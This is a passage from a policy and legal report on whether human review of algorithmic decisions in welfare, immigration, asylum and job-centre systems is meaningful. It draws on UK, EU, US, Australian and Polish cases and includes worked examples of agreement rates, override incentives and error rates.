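- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The official must do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people with no review at all.

Article 22D also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a certain kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore classify a fairly cursory review as meaningful.

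The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who never used that opportunity would still meet this standard, but a rent official who did the same would fail the ICO's test.

### What an authority gains by adding a person

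Under both European and British rules, an authority that adds a meaningful reviewer no longer has to meet the requirements for automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, presents this to employers as a choice between involving a person meaningfully in every decision and automating with the safeguards applied.

The choice is reasonable if the involvement is real. If an official has read and weighed a claimant's file, the claimant has less need for a right to human review. She still loses something, because Article 22C no longer entitles her to information about the decision, and even an attentive official can be wrong. But a human has made the decision, and she can appeal a refused benefit in the ordinary way.

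A token review can look the same from outside as a real one. Suppose the rent office has an official approve 300 refusals a day and records each as a human decision. It saves the cost of reading the files and providing the safeguards. This is unlawful under the ICO's test, but the laundry worker would struggle to find out. Her letter has an official's name on it, and the office has dropped the safeguards, including the information that might have made her suspicious. The authority is the first judge of whether its review is good enough, and it has a financial reason to decide that it is.

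An organisation can overstate human involvement without acting in bad faith. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that the decisions were in practice solely automated. In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the candidates rated green and only glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. People designed the scoring, but that doesn't count as human involvement in these decisions because they did it long before any of these candidates applied.

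Human involvement can be meaningful in some cases and a formality in others, even within the same office on the same day. In the rent office, flagged claimants would be the group at risk if officials treated a flag as sufficient reason to refuse a claim.

### The Department of Homeland Security

On paper, the American federal rules avoid this incentive, because under memorandum M-25-21 having a human in the loop does not by itself stop AI from being classed as high-impact. The memorandum also recognises risks that arise when the people making a decision do not know how far AI influenced it. However, AI counts as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for the decision or action, and OMB confirms in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without meeting that test. An agency can therefore argue that its AI is not high-impact because its reviewer decides on other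 grounds.

Critics accuse the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, of doing this too readily. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* examined the department's inventory of AI uses under the previous administration's rules, which were similar to those in the current memorandum. DHS had classified 39 of 158 active uses as affecting rights or safety. In many other cases, it appeared to have concluded that a tool did not affect rights because a human reviewed its output. Just Security also pointed out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one.

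The inventory that DHS published in January 2026 listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 were in categories presumed to be high-impact, but DHS determined that they were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS said its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. It gave a similar reason for most of the 46, saying that the technology plays a supporting role.

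A July update changed some of these classifications. DHS downgraded a database that officers use in screening visa applications, explaining that it works as an advanced search function. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS also downgraded an identity tool for travellers, but gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had previously published. One airport security tool moved up to high-impact. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on either version of the inventory, so this account relies on the inventory entries for the department's reasoning.

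Those entries partly rebut critics such as Froude (2026), who writes in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the department has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact because a human always reviews the output. That claim is too broad, since the 51 high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app immigration agents use to check faces and fingerprints. The reasons quoted for ELITE and the visa database also concern what the tools produce rather than who reviews it.

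Froude also argues that nobody can review an output independently, because it influences them as soon as they have seen it. This argument is too broad, since it would make almost any AI tool a principal basis for what its user does next. Froude's example of the surveillance towers on the border is more persuasive. The towers detect movement, classify whether it is likely to be a person and alert border agents. Froude quotes DHS's explanation that the AI only signals when something it has learned to recognise is there. An agent can check an alert by looking at the image, but cannot check everything the tower ignored. The two sides seem to have different decisions in mind. An agent who meets someone in the desert has other grounds for deciding whether to detain them, while the decision to send agents to that spot may rest almost entirely on the alert. The memorandum covers "decisions or actions",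 so the critics have a good case that sending the agents counts.

The government's personnel office gives the fullest official explanation of "principal basis". Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on what actually justified a decision. If an official reads an applicant's documents, assesses them against the requirements and uses them to justify the result, an AI summary generally isn't a principal basis. The use is high-impact if officials in practice approve the outputs without independently reviewing the record, or if their reasons for an adverse decision merely restate the AI's.

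This guidance covers hiring and does not bind DHS in its enforcement work, but it shows that for a downgrade to be convincing, DHS would have to describe what officers examine besides the tool's output and keep records showing that they do. Kupor asks what happens in practice, and a statement that the tool plays a supporting role describes only the intended process.

### Quasi-automation

The EDPS uses Wagner's (2019) term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people make decisions under the influence of a system's recommendations. Read literally, this would cover all decision support, including cases where an official considers a recommendation and rejects it. The term is more useful if limited to cases where an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. According to the EDPS, such a process is in effect equivalent to an automated one.

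The EDPS proposes a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The deployer would treat the system as if it operated autonomously and apply effective human oversight, for instance by designing the screen to make the official think critically. The EDPS offers this as advice on good practice, not as an interpretation of Article 22. If it were a legal rule, it would largely reverse the incentive created by the current tests, because the rent office would have to treat its officials' decisions as automated until it had evidence that the officials really decide. The presumption would still need a measure of heavy reliance, and the obvious one is how often officials agree with the system.

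The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which police in Durham, northern England, deployed in 2017. It classified people as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool. Observers reported that the scores "guided decisions" on whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but its account doesn't establish that, because officers would also frequently follow a tool that was usually right. The EDPS would need to show that officers accepted scores despite available evidence against them.

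Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept to the system's risk level in 95% of cases. This rate is compatible with excellent, worthless or harmful oversight, so it does not prove that the officers were a formality, as readers often assume.

### Why an agreement rate proves little

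In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the system produces 50 wrong outputs. Each case has only two possible decisions, such as grant or refuse, so overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a correct one creates an error.

Three officials each review the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The first overrides exactly those 50 and leaves no errors. The second overrides 50 at random, which on average corrects 2.5 errors and overturns 47.5 correct outputs. That leaves 95 errors, half of them missed and half new. The third approves everything and leaves the original 50 errors.

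| Official | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 | 95% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The first two officials have the same agreement rate, although one is perfect and the other nearly doubles the system's errors. A lower agreement rate isn't a sign of better review either, because the official who approves everything does less damage than the one who overrides at random.

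In general, if $w$ outputs are wrong, the official overrides $k$ of them all, and $h$ of those overrides hit a wrong output, the number of errors left is

$$E = (w - h) + (k - h) = w + k - 2h$$

The first bracket counts the wrong outputs that the official missed, and the second counts the false alarms. An agreement rate gives only $k$, the number of overrides. With 50 wrong outputs and 50 overrides, the number of errors can range from 0 to 100, depending on $h$, the number of overrides that are right. The official improves on the system only if more than half of the overrides are right, and experiments can test whether real officials manage this.

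The agreement rate is more informative if the authority also knows how often the system is wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, an official with a 95% agreement rate would have overridden only 50, so at least 150 errors would have got through. For VioGén, even the number of wrong outputs is hard to establish, because a high rating can lead the police to protect the woman, and the protection may prevent the attack. The absence of an attack therefore does not show that the rating was too high.

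When a system is accurate, a high agreement rate does not show whether officials were meaningfully involved. An official might read all 1,000 files with care, find that the system was right every time and finish with an agreement rate of 100%. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the British regulator's early advice, under which decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers both routinely agree with the outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed them". A high rate is therefore a reason to look for evidence of genuine assessment.

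To tell the first two officials apart, the rent office could have an experienced colleague decide some of the same cases again without seeing the system's output or the original decision. If the colleague redid all 50 overrides and judged correctly, they would agree with the first official in all 50 and with the second in two or three. The colleague should also redo a random sample of the claims in which the official agreed with the system. In a sample of 100, they would find no errors by the first official and about five by the second. Successful appeals are a poorer guide, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal, and people wrongly granted a benefit have no reason to.

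These checks measure results. To find out whether the official exercised any judgment, the office needs records of how each decision was made. It could have officials enter a provisional decision before they see the output, and then record whether they changed it. Officials should also record reasons that cite evidence, such as the employer's letter about overtime, for approvals as well as overrides. If they explain only overrides, the office learns nothing about the other 950 cases. Logs of which documents an official opened, and for how long, can reveal the worst cases. An official who approved a refusal in eight seconds without opening the payslips did not weigh them, but one who spent ten minutes on the file may still have deferred to the flag.

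The office should also break down the agreement rate by type of output. Suppose the system flags 100 of the 1,000 claims, and an official accepts every flag but overrides the system on 50 of the 900 unflagged claims. The agreement rate is 95% overall but 100% for flagged claims, so someone who saw only the overall rate could not tell that no flagged claimant had benefited from an override.

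## The authority to decide, in law and in the office

An official who never overrides a fraud flag may have checked every one and found it correct. Or the official may lack the legal power to override flags, work in an office that does not allow it, or wrongly believe that the office forbids it. Training in how to read a score would not solve any of these last three problems.

Decision authority is the legal power to decide a case together with the practical freedom to use it. The legal power comes from a statute or a valid delegation. The freedom depends on what the office's instructions, managers and software permit, and on what the official believes the rules are and expects to happen if they depart from the AI system's output. The AI Act will require deployers to give overseers "authority", and a public body could read that as requiring only a signed delegation.

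### The legal power

British administrative law had rules about officials letting someone else make their decisions long before computers could make them. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) works out how those rules apply to automated systems. The lecture has no legal force, and much of it concerns what courts may do in future.

When legislation requires a particular person to make a decision, the rule against improper delegation prevents that person from handing it to someone else. Otherwise, the person Parliament chose would not be deciding and could avoid answering for the result. Ministers could not run their departments if they had to make every such decision themselves, so courts also recognise the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory. Under this principle, a properly authorised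 official in a minister's department can use a power that a statute gives to the minister, and the law treats the official's decision as the minister's.

Lord Sales warns departments not to assume that the principle extends to machines. Courts read it into statutes by implication, and legislators often had not considered automated decisions, even in fairly recent statutes. The same warning applies to statutes that expressly let someone delegate a decision to another person. But courts treat Acts of Parliament as "always speaking", so old words can apply to new conditions, and a judge might find that a statute covers decisions made by software. A department that relies on such a ruling puts every decision the system makes at risk.

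The risk is much smaller if an official actively decides each case with the system's help. If a human is only on the loop, or out of it, the department must first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions this way.

A department might reply that software isn't a delegate and merely applies a rule the minister has adopted. This answer avoids the delegation problem but raises another, because the law also limits how rigidly an authority can apply its own rules.

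### Fettering and dictation

Officials with a discretionary power must consider each case on its merits and be prepared to depart from policy. If they refuse to, they fetter their discretion, which is unlawful. In the British Oxygen case, the government had a policy of not paying investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and refused a grant to a company that had bought a huge number of gas cylinders. The House of Lords accepted the policy, holding that an authority may follow a general rule as long as it is willing to listen to people who say their case is different.

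How far this rule helps the laundry worker depends on what the official is deciding. If the law sets her benefit according to her income, the official has no discretion over the amount and only needs to get the income right. If the law lets the office waive an overpayment because of hardship, the official has discretion, and would fetter it by automatically refusing to waive overpayments for flagged claimants.

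Lord Sales suggests that courts may find automated systems unsuitable where officials need to use discretion case by case and the algorithm is not sensitive enough. He also doubts that AI is currently suited to evaluative judgments, such as whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community". A person can always raise a relevant circumstance that the system was not trained to handle, and the official must not refuse to consider it.

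A closely related fault is dictation, where an official who may take advice lets the adviser make the decision. In a 1970 case about a gravel pit, the housing minister had a policy of refusing planning permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, and refused it on that basis. The court quashed the decision because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. An official who refuses every claim that a fraud system flags is in much the same position as the housing minister.

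These rules also limit what managers can tell their staff to do. If a statute gives officials discretion and a manager forbids them to depart from the score, the instruction may make their decisions unlawful. An official who wants to override the score then has legal support, but that may not help much in a dispute with the manager.

### Conditions for relying on a system

Lord Sales concludes that a public authority could lawfully use a system if the human decision-maker can show that their oversight was meaningful rather than "a token gesture", that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. These conditions resemble the ICO's test for meaningful involvement, but a court may quash the decision if the public authority fails to meet them.

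People with the competence to judge a system do not always have the authority to change it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

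The condition about relevant data comes from another old rule, that decision-makers must consider everything relevant and ignore everything irrelevant. An official who reads the flag but not the employer's letter has failed to consider something relevant. An official can also make a mistake by using an output for a purpose it was not designed for. If the rent office bought its fraud score to choose which claims to check, a high score is a reason to check the claim, but treating it as evidence of fraud could be unlawful. Lord Sales wants courts to ask whether the official considered how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, how much weight to give factors outside the algorithm, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction.

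Lord Sales also gives an example of a use that these rules should allow, a triage system that raises "red flags" for an official to look into in more detail. The rent office's system fits that description if officials do look into the flags.

### Consistency is a public value too

If officials are free to depart from the output, similar people may get different results. One official may accept the laundry worker's explanation while another refuses her workmate, who has the same payslips and letter. Software would treat the two workers alike, which Lord Sales counts among its benefits, since an immigration or welfare official cannot check their reasoning against every past decision.

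Courts have also come to value consistent policies more highly. The Supreme Court has held that, in some circumstances, a person has a right to have their application decided under the state's adopted policy. However, it treats equal treatment as generally desirable, not as a free-standing principle of administrative law. An authority still may not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases", a limit set by an older judgment.

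This is a good argument for having a policy and following it in ordinary cases, but it supports following a system only if the system applies the policy correctly. The rent office's policy is to count a claimant's real income, and its software mistakes back pay for a monthly wage. An official who always accepts the flag therefore repeats the software's mistake consistently instead of following the policy. Robodebt's averaging also applied an error consistently.

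Uneven overrides remain a problem. The office can reduce it by listing common grounds for overriding, such as a lump sum of back pay, and by telling officials how their colleagues have handled similar files. Overrides that go against the claimant need extra care. If the authority wants to depart from a policy that favours someone, fairness may require giving that person a chance to respond first.

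### When is a letter a decision?

All these rules assume that somebody made a decision. The Federal Court of Australia considered whether anyone had done so in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a dispute over a computer-generated letter.

Joseph Pintarich had filed several years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by telephone in December 2014. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

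Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the result before it went out. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed the interest, and in 2016 waived only part of it.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived the interest, so the office had no power to decide the matter again. Two of the three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the interest had been waived, but he still lost. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires someone to reach a conclusion by "a mental process" and then express it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about the interest.

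The third judge, Duncan Kerr, would have allowed the appeal. He reasoned that people sometimes make decisions without explicit thought, or make a different decision from the one they intended. A court order is still an order if the judge makes a slip in it. Kerr would have asked whether an authorised officer, doing their normal work, had done something that outsiders would understand as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by citing an officer's private thoughts. He added that the law's idea of a decision "cannot be static", because machines now make decisions without any human mental input.

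The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought it unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this because human and automated decisions now depend so heavily on each other. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's view stands. In *Addressing Disconnection*, Huggins (2021) identifies the courts' emphasis on a human mental process as one of the points where automated decisions fit administrative law badly.

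The ruling concerned one power to waive interest, so it does not make every automated decision in Australia void, and some Australian statutes expressly provide that a computer's decision counts as the agency's. Where a statute has no such provision, an authority could use the majority's test to escape from a favourable letter, as the tax office did, while a claimant might use it to argue that an automated refusal was never a decision. Kerr's approach seems better for people who receive such letters, because they can read the letter but cannot know what the officer was thinking. Its drawback is that an agency would have to either stand by some of its mistakes or correct them through a separate legal process.

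### The A$75,000 limit

Celantano had more legal authority than he believed. By law, he could waive any amount of interest, but an internal policy stated that officers at his level should waive no more than A$75,000, and he thought the policy bound him. He therefore sent the request, with his recommendation, to a senior officer whose legal power to waive interest was no greater than his own. The courts treated his mistaken belief as part of the evidence that he had not made a decision.

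An employer may reasonably want a senior person to review decisions about large sums. But an officer who mistakes a limit set by the office for one set by law won't think to ask for an exception, even when a case deserves one.

### Poland's job centres

Poland is a useful case for studying permission and belief across a whole public service because its software recorded when staff changed the output. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It added up points for 24 items, some from the register, such as age and disability, and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people fell into the first profile, for those closest to finding a job, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. People in the third profile could apply for very little support, and most were offered none.

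According to a judgment of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, the statute gave the county labour office the power to set a profile. These offices belonged to local government. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, explain that the labour ministry did not directly control how the offices distributed help, but could influence them indirectly through legislation and by developing their software. Niklas adds that the software did not fully match the legal text, including the rules for changing a profile.

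The algorithm was supposed to advise, and the counsellor had the final say. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that a counsellor who wanted to change a person's profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Training materials said counsellors could make a change if they sensed a mismatch between an unemployed person's attitude and their answers. This invited counsellors to distrust the person more than the algorithm.

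Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. At that rate, a counsellor with the average 2014 caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had made a change at least once, so at least that many knew they could.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the override rate was low mainly because counsellors lacked time, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Writing a justification took time they did not have and left a record that the ministry could inspect. The override rate doesn't measure how much each of these reasons contributed to their reluctance.

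Accuracy is unlikely to explain why counsellors left the profiles alone. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

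The official override rate also misses cases in which counsellors influenced the result without a formal override. Homelessness was not among the 22 permitted answers to the interview question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. A counsellor who chose answers with a particular profile in mind could determine the result without pressing the override button. Counsellors therefore had more freedom in practice than the override rate suggests, but supervisors and unemployed people could not see some of the ways they used it. The unemployed people could not check which answers had been ticked and had no procedure for appealing against the profile.

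Practice also varied between offices. In many, staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Every office had the same statute and software, so these differences must have come largely from local managers, workloads and habits.

The scheme ended because of a 2018 Constitutional Tribunal ruling that was unrelated to overrides. The Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in the statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving that to the government. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

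### What an override costs the official

Officials can reasonably fear the consequences of overriding a system even when their office officially allows it. An official who overrides a flag on a claim that turns out to be fraudulent has left a signed record of the mistake, whereas one who accepts a wrong flag has followed the system's suggestion, and the claimant may never appeal. The EDPS adds that officials may feel unqualified to challenge a system that works with complex or specialised data.

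A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an official cares only about staying out of trouble and thinks that a flag has probability $p$ of being wrong. Accepting a wrong flag brings an amount of trouble $B_a$, overriding a correct one brings $B_o$, and writing the reasons for an override costs $c$. The official will override only if $p B_a$ is greater than $(1-p)B_o + c$, which means

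$$p > \frac{B_o + c}{B_a + B_o}$$

If a wrong override brings four times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance, and writing the reasons takes no effort, the official needs to be more than 80% sure that the flag is wrong before overriding it. If writing the reasons is half as much trouble as a wrong acceptance, the threshold rises to 90%. An official who is 75% sure would let the refusal stand in either case, although three out of four such refusals would be mistakes.

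If the office treated both kinds of mistake alike and required reasons as full for accepting a flag as for overriding it, the threshold would fall to 50%, above which overrides reduce errors. Real officials are less selfish than those in the model, and many would take a risk for a claimant they believed. But the model shows that an office can suppress overrides without forbidding them.

### An officer who doubts a flag

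Suppose an official opens the laundry worker's file, sees the fraud flag and finds her employer's letter about overtime. The official thinks the flag is probably wrong but isn't certain. What happens next depends on the office's answers to several questions, which it should already have put in writing.

The official first needs to know what they may change. Granting this month's claim will not help for long if the system still has the wrong monthly wage and flags the claimant again in April. The written answer should state whether the official can correct the income figure, remove the flag and release a payment, as well as decide the claim. It should also distinguish limits set by law from those set by the office, so that nobody repeats Celantano's mistake.

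The question "On what grounds?" is harder to answer well. A useful list of grounds would include evidence the system did not use, a known fault such as its treatment of back pay, and a circumstance it was not built to consider. The list has to stay open, because a closed list could fetter the official's discretion. The office could add a final ground for any other relevant circumstance, as long as the official explains it.

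Some offices will want a second person to agree before an official overrides the system, as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires for some overrides in child protection. A supervisor may catch a careless or corrupt override. But if only overrides need approval, accepting the flag becomes the quicker choice, and the supervisor may end up making the decision. The office should say how soon the supervisor must answer and what happens if the two disagree. A supervisor who insists on refusal should sign it and give the reasons, so that the record shows who decided.

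The office could tell officials to record, when they make the decision, the evidence they relied on and a sentence or two on why it outweighs the flag. Timing matters because, as Lord Sales explains, courts are reluctant to accept new reasons that an authority gives only after someone challenges its decision. He expects courts to be equally cautious about automated decisions.

The official's last question is what protects them if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose the official grants the claim and the laundry worker later turns out to have had a second job. The office could promise in advance to judge the override by what was in the file that day and whether the official considered it honestly. The promise would not cover an official who ignored evidence or helped a friend. To keep the promise, managers would also have to leave reasonable overrides out of performance ratings and review accepted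 flags as closely as rejected ones.

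## What an official must know about a system's strengths and weaknesses

An official who is free to override fraud flags needs to know the particular system well enough to decide which ones to override. The rent official doesn't need to understand how the software turns payroll records into a score. But they do need to know what the score predicts, which documents the software never reads, how often it is wrong and about whom, what kinds of case it handles badly, and what a given score means. Article 14 of the AI Act covers this in general terms, as understanding the system's capacities and limitations.

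### The question the system answers

By law, the rent official must determine how much the laundry worker earned. The fraud system measures how closely her claim resembles past claims that contained fraud or error. This is useful because claims that resemble those past claims often do misstate income, but the resemblance doesn't establish what she earned.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, uses homelessness to illustrate the gap between a tool's prediction and the legal decision an official must make. English law gives priority to homeless applicants who are vulnerable because of old age, mental illness, physical disability or some other special reason. A council has to decide whether an applicant meets that test, and a tool that predicts past findings of vulnerability does not apply it.

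Suppose a council trains such a tool on ten years of its own decisions. Its officers rarely found young men with depression vulnerable, mostly because few of these men brought medical evidence. The tool therefore gives a low score to a 23-year-old man with depression, even though he has a detailed report from a psychiatrist. The score may be an excellent prediction of what officers used to decide, but it is poor evidence of whether he is vulnerable.

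The legal test can also change. Until 2015, English councils compared the applicant with an ordinary homeless person, who might well be ill already. In *Hotak v Southwark*, the UK Supreme Court told them to compare the applicant with an ordinary person who became homeless, which is an easier test for applicants to meet. A tool trained on decisions from before that judgment would reproduce the old test, and the council would not detect the error if it measured the tool's accuracy against those same decisions.

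In *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, Williams writes that the difficulties algorithms raise for administrative law include their use of correlation instead of causation and the choice of metrics for evaluating them. The homelessness tool has both problems, because it relies on whatever correlated with past findings and scores well on the obvious metric by doing so.

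### Missing documents and uneven errors

An official who knows that the rent system does not use the employer's letter can treat the letter as new information that might change the result. One who assumes that the system already used the letter will think it raised the flag despite what the letter says, and so has less reason to read the letter.

Error rates are harder to convey, because a single accuracy figure leaves out most of what the official needs to know. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain undeclared income. The system flags 40 of those 50, but also flags 95 of the 950 honest claims. It has classified 895 claims correctly, so the supplier can advertise an accuracy of nearly 90%. Yet only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, because honest claims are so much more common that a 10% error rate among them produces most of the flags.

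The flags may also mean different things for different people. In the table below, 100 of the 1,000 claimants have irregular pay, like the laundry worker.

| Claimants | Undeclared income, flagged | Honest, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 4 of 5 | 38 of 95 | 10% |
| Regular pay | 36 of 45 | 57 of 855 | 39% |
| Everyone | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |

The system catches 80% of undeclared income both among claimants with regular pay and among those with irregular pay, so an auditor who looked only at missed fraud would see no difference between the groups. But it flags 40% of honest claimants with irregular pay, compared with about 7% of those with regular pay. Before opening the laundry worker's file, the official should think it about 10% likely that her flag is right, and the letter should lower that estimate further.

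A score can mislead even when it is calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.3 prove to be wrong 30% of the time. With the same figures, if the system gave every flagged claim a score of 0.3, the score would be calibrated for claimants as a whole but too high for people with irregular pay and too low for everyone else. A written summary usually has no score, and it can be just as fluent when the model has left something out.

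Knowing the conditions in which a system fails is even more useful. An official can tell from the 40% figure to be careful with anyone whose pay is irregular. An official who also knows about the back-pay fault can recognise it in a particular file and correct it.

### Tameside and the duty to inquire

English law may already require public authorities to find out about a system's strengths and weaknesses. The duty to inquire is named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils, with non-selective comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils in a hurry, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

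As Huq explains, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Both of Diplock's questions apply to the homelessness tool. An officer who adopts its prediction may be answering the wrong question, and may not know how well the tool predicts what it was designed to predict.

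Later courts have applied the duty cautiously. In the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, about the remains of Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed (the Wednesbury standard), not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the court added that having the relevant information is more important when an authority has wide discretion.

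Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the tool.

According to Huq, the administrative lawyer Paul Craig argues in his textbook that the duty should be stricter where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the Wednesbury standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can be demanding enough, because if an authority relies substantially on a tool's recommendation, information about the tool can become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

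The disagreement matters most when an authority has tested a system badly. If the rent office has never tested its fraud system, it could lose under either approach. If it ran a small pilot and asked a few officials whether they liked the system, it could argue under the Wednesbury standard that a reasonable authority might have been satisfied. Craig's version would let a judge examine whether the pilot was good enough, but it would also involve judges in the design of trials.

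Courts may expect more of officials where liberty is at stake. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case, *R (AH and IS)*, which suggests that the home secretary has a more demanding duty of inquiry in some detention decisions than lawyers had thought. The case concerns detaining migrants, not software, but it somewhat supports Huq's view that existing law can be extended.

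An individual caseworker cannot measure a system's error rate, so the authority has to do most of this inquiry. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats the Tameside duty as one possible route for challenging public bodies' failures to collect systemic information, which would include error rates. The authority may in turn depend on its supplier. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often not in the best position to identify risks. Even a thorough inquiry does little for the laundry worker unless the official who opens her file sees the results.

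### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two AI tools. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises a claimant's interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The report is the result of a six-month investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended.

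The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots. The summarisation tool had two eight-week trials in 2024, with 60 caseworkers using it in the first, 45 in the second, and 15 in a comparison group each time. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a trial of the search tool from October to December 2024, 50 caseworkers who used it saved an average of 37 minutes per case compared with 30 who did not. The times were self-reported, and the offices were included because they were available.

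Technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants during the pilot, but it left untested whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary. The Home Office found no sign that the tool improved or worsened the quality of decisions, but that finding applies only to summaries a specialist had already approved.

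In a survey after the first trial, 23% of the 26 respondents, or about six caseworkers, said they were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries had passed the specialists' check, but caseworkers could not easily settle their doubts because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. For the search tool, 5% of 39 respondents, or two people, said they were not fully confident. The evaluation includes no measured error rate for that tool.

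In eleven interviews after the second trial, no caseworker felt that the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, since people are often unaware of what has influenced them. The quality check was better evidence because assessors reviewed a sample of the decisions, but the Home Office did not publish the sample size.

#### What ministers said and what later checks found

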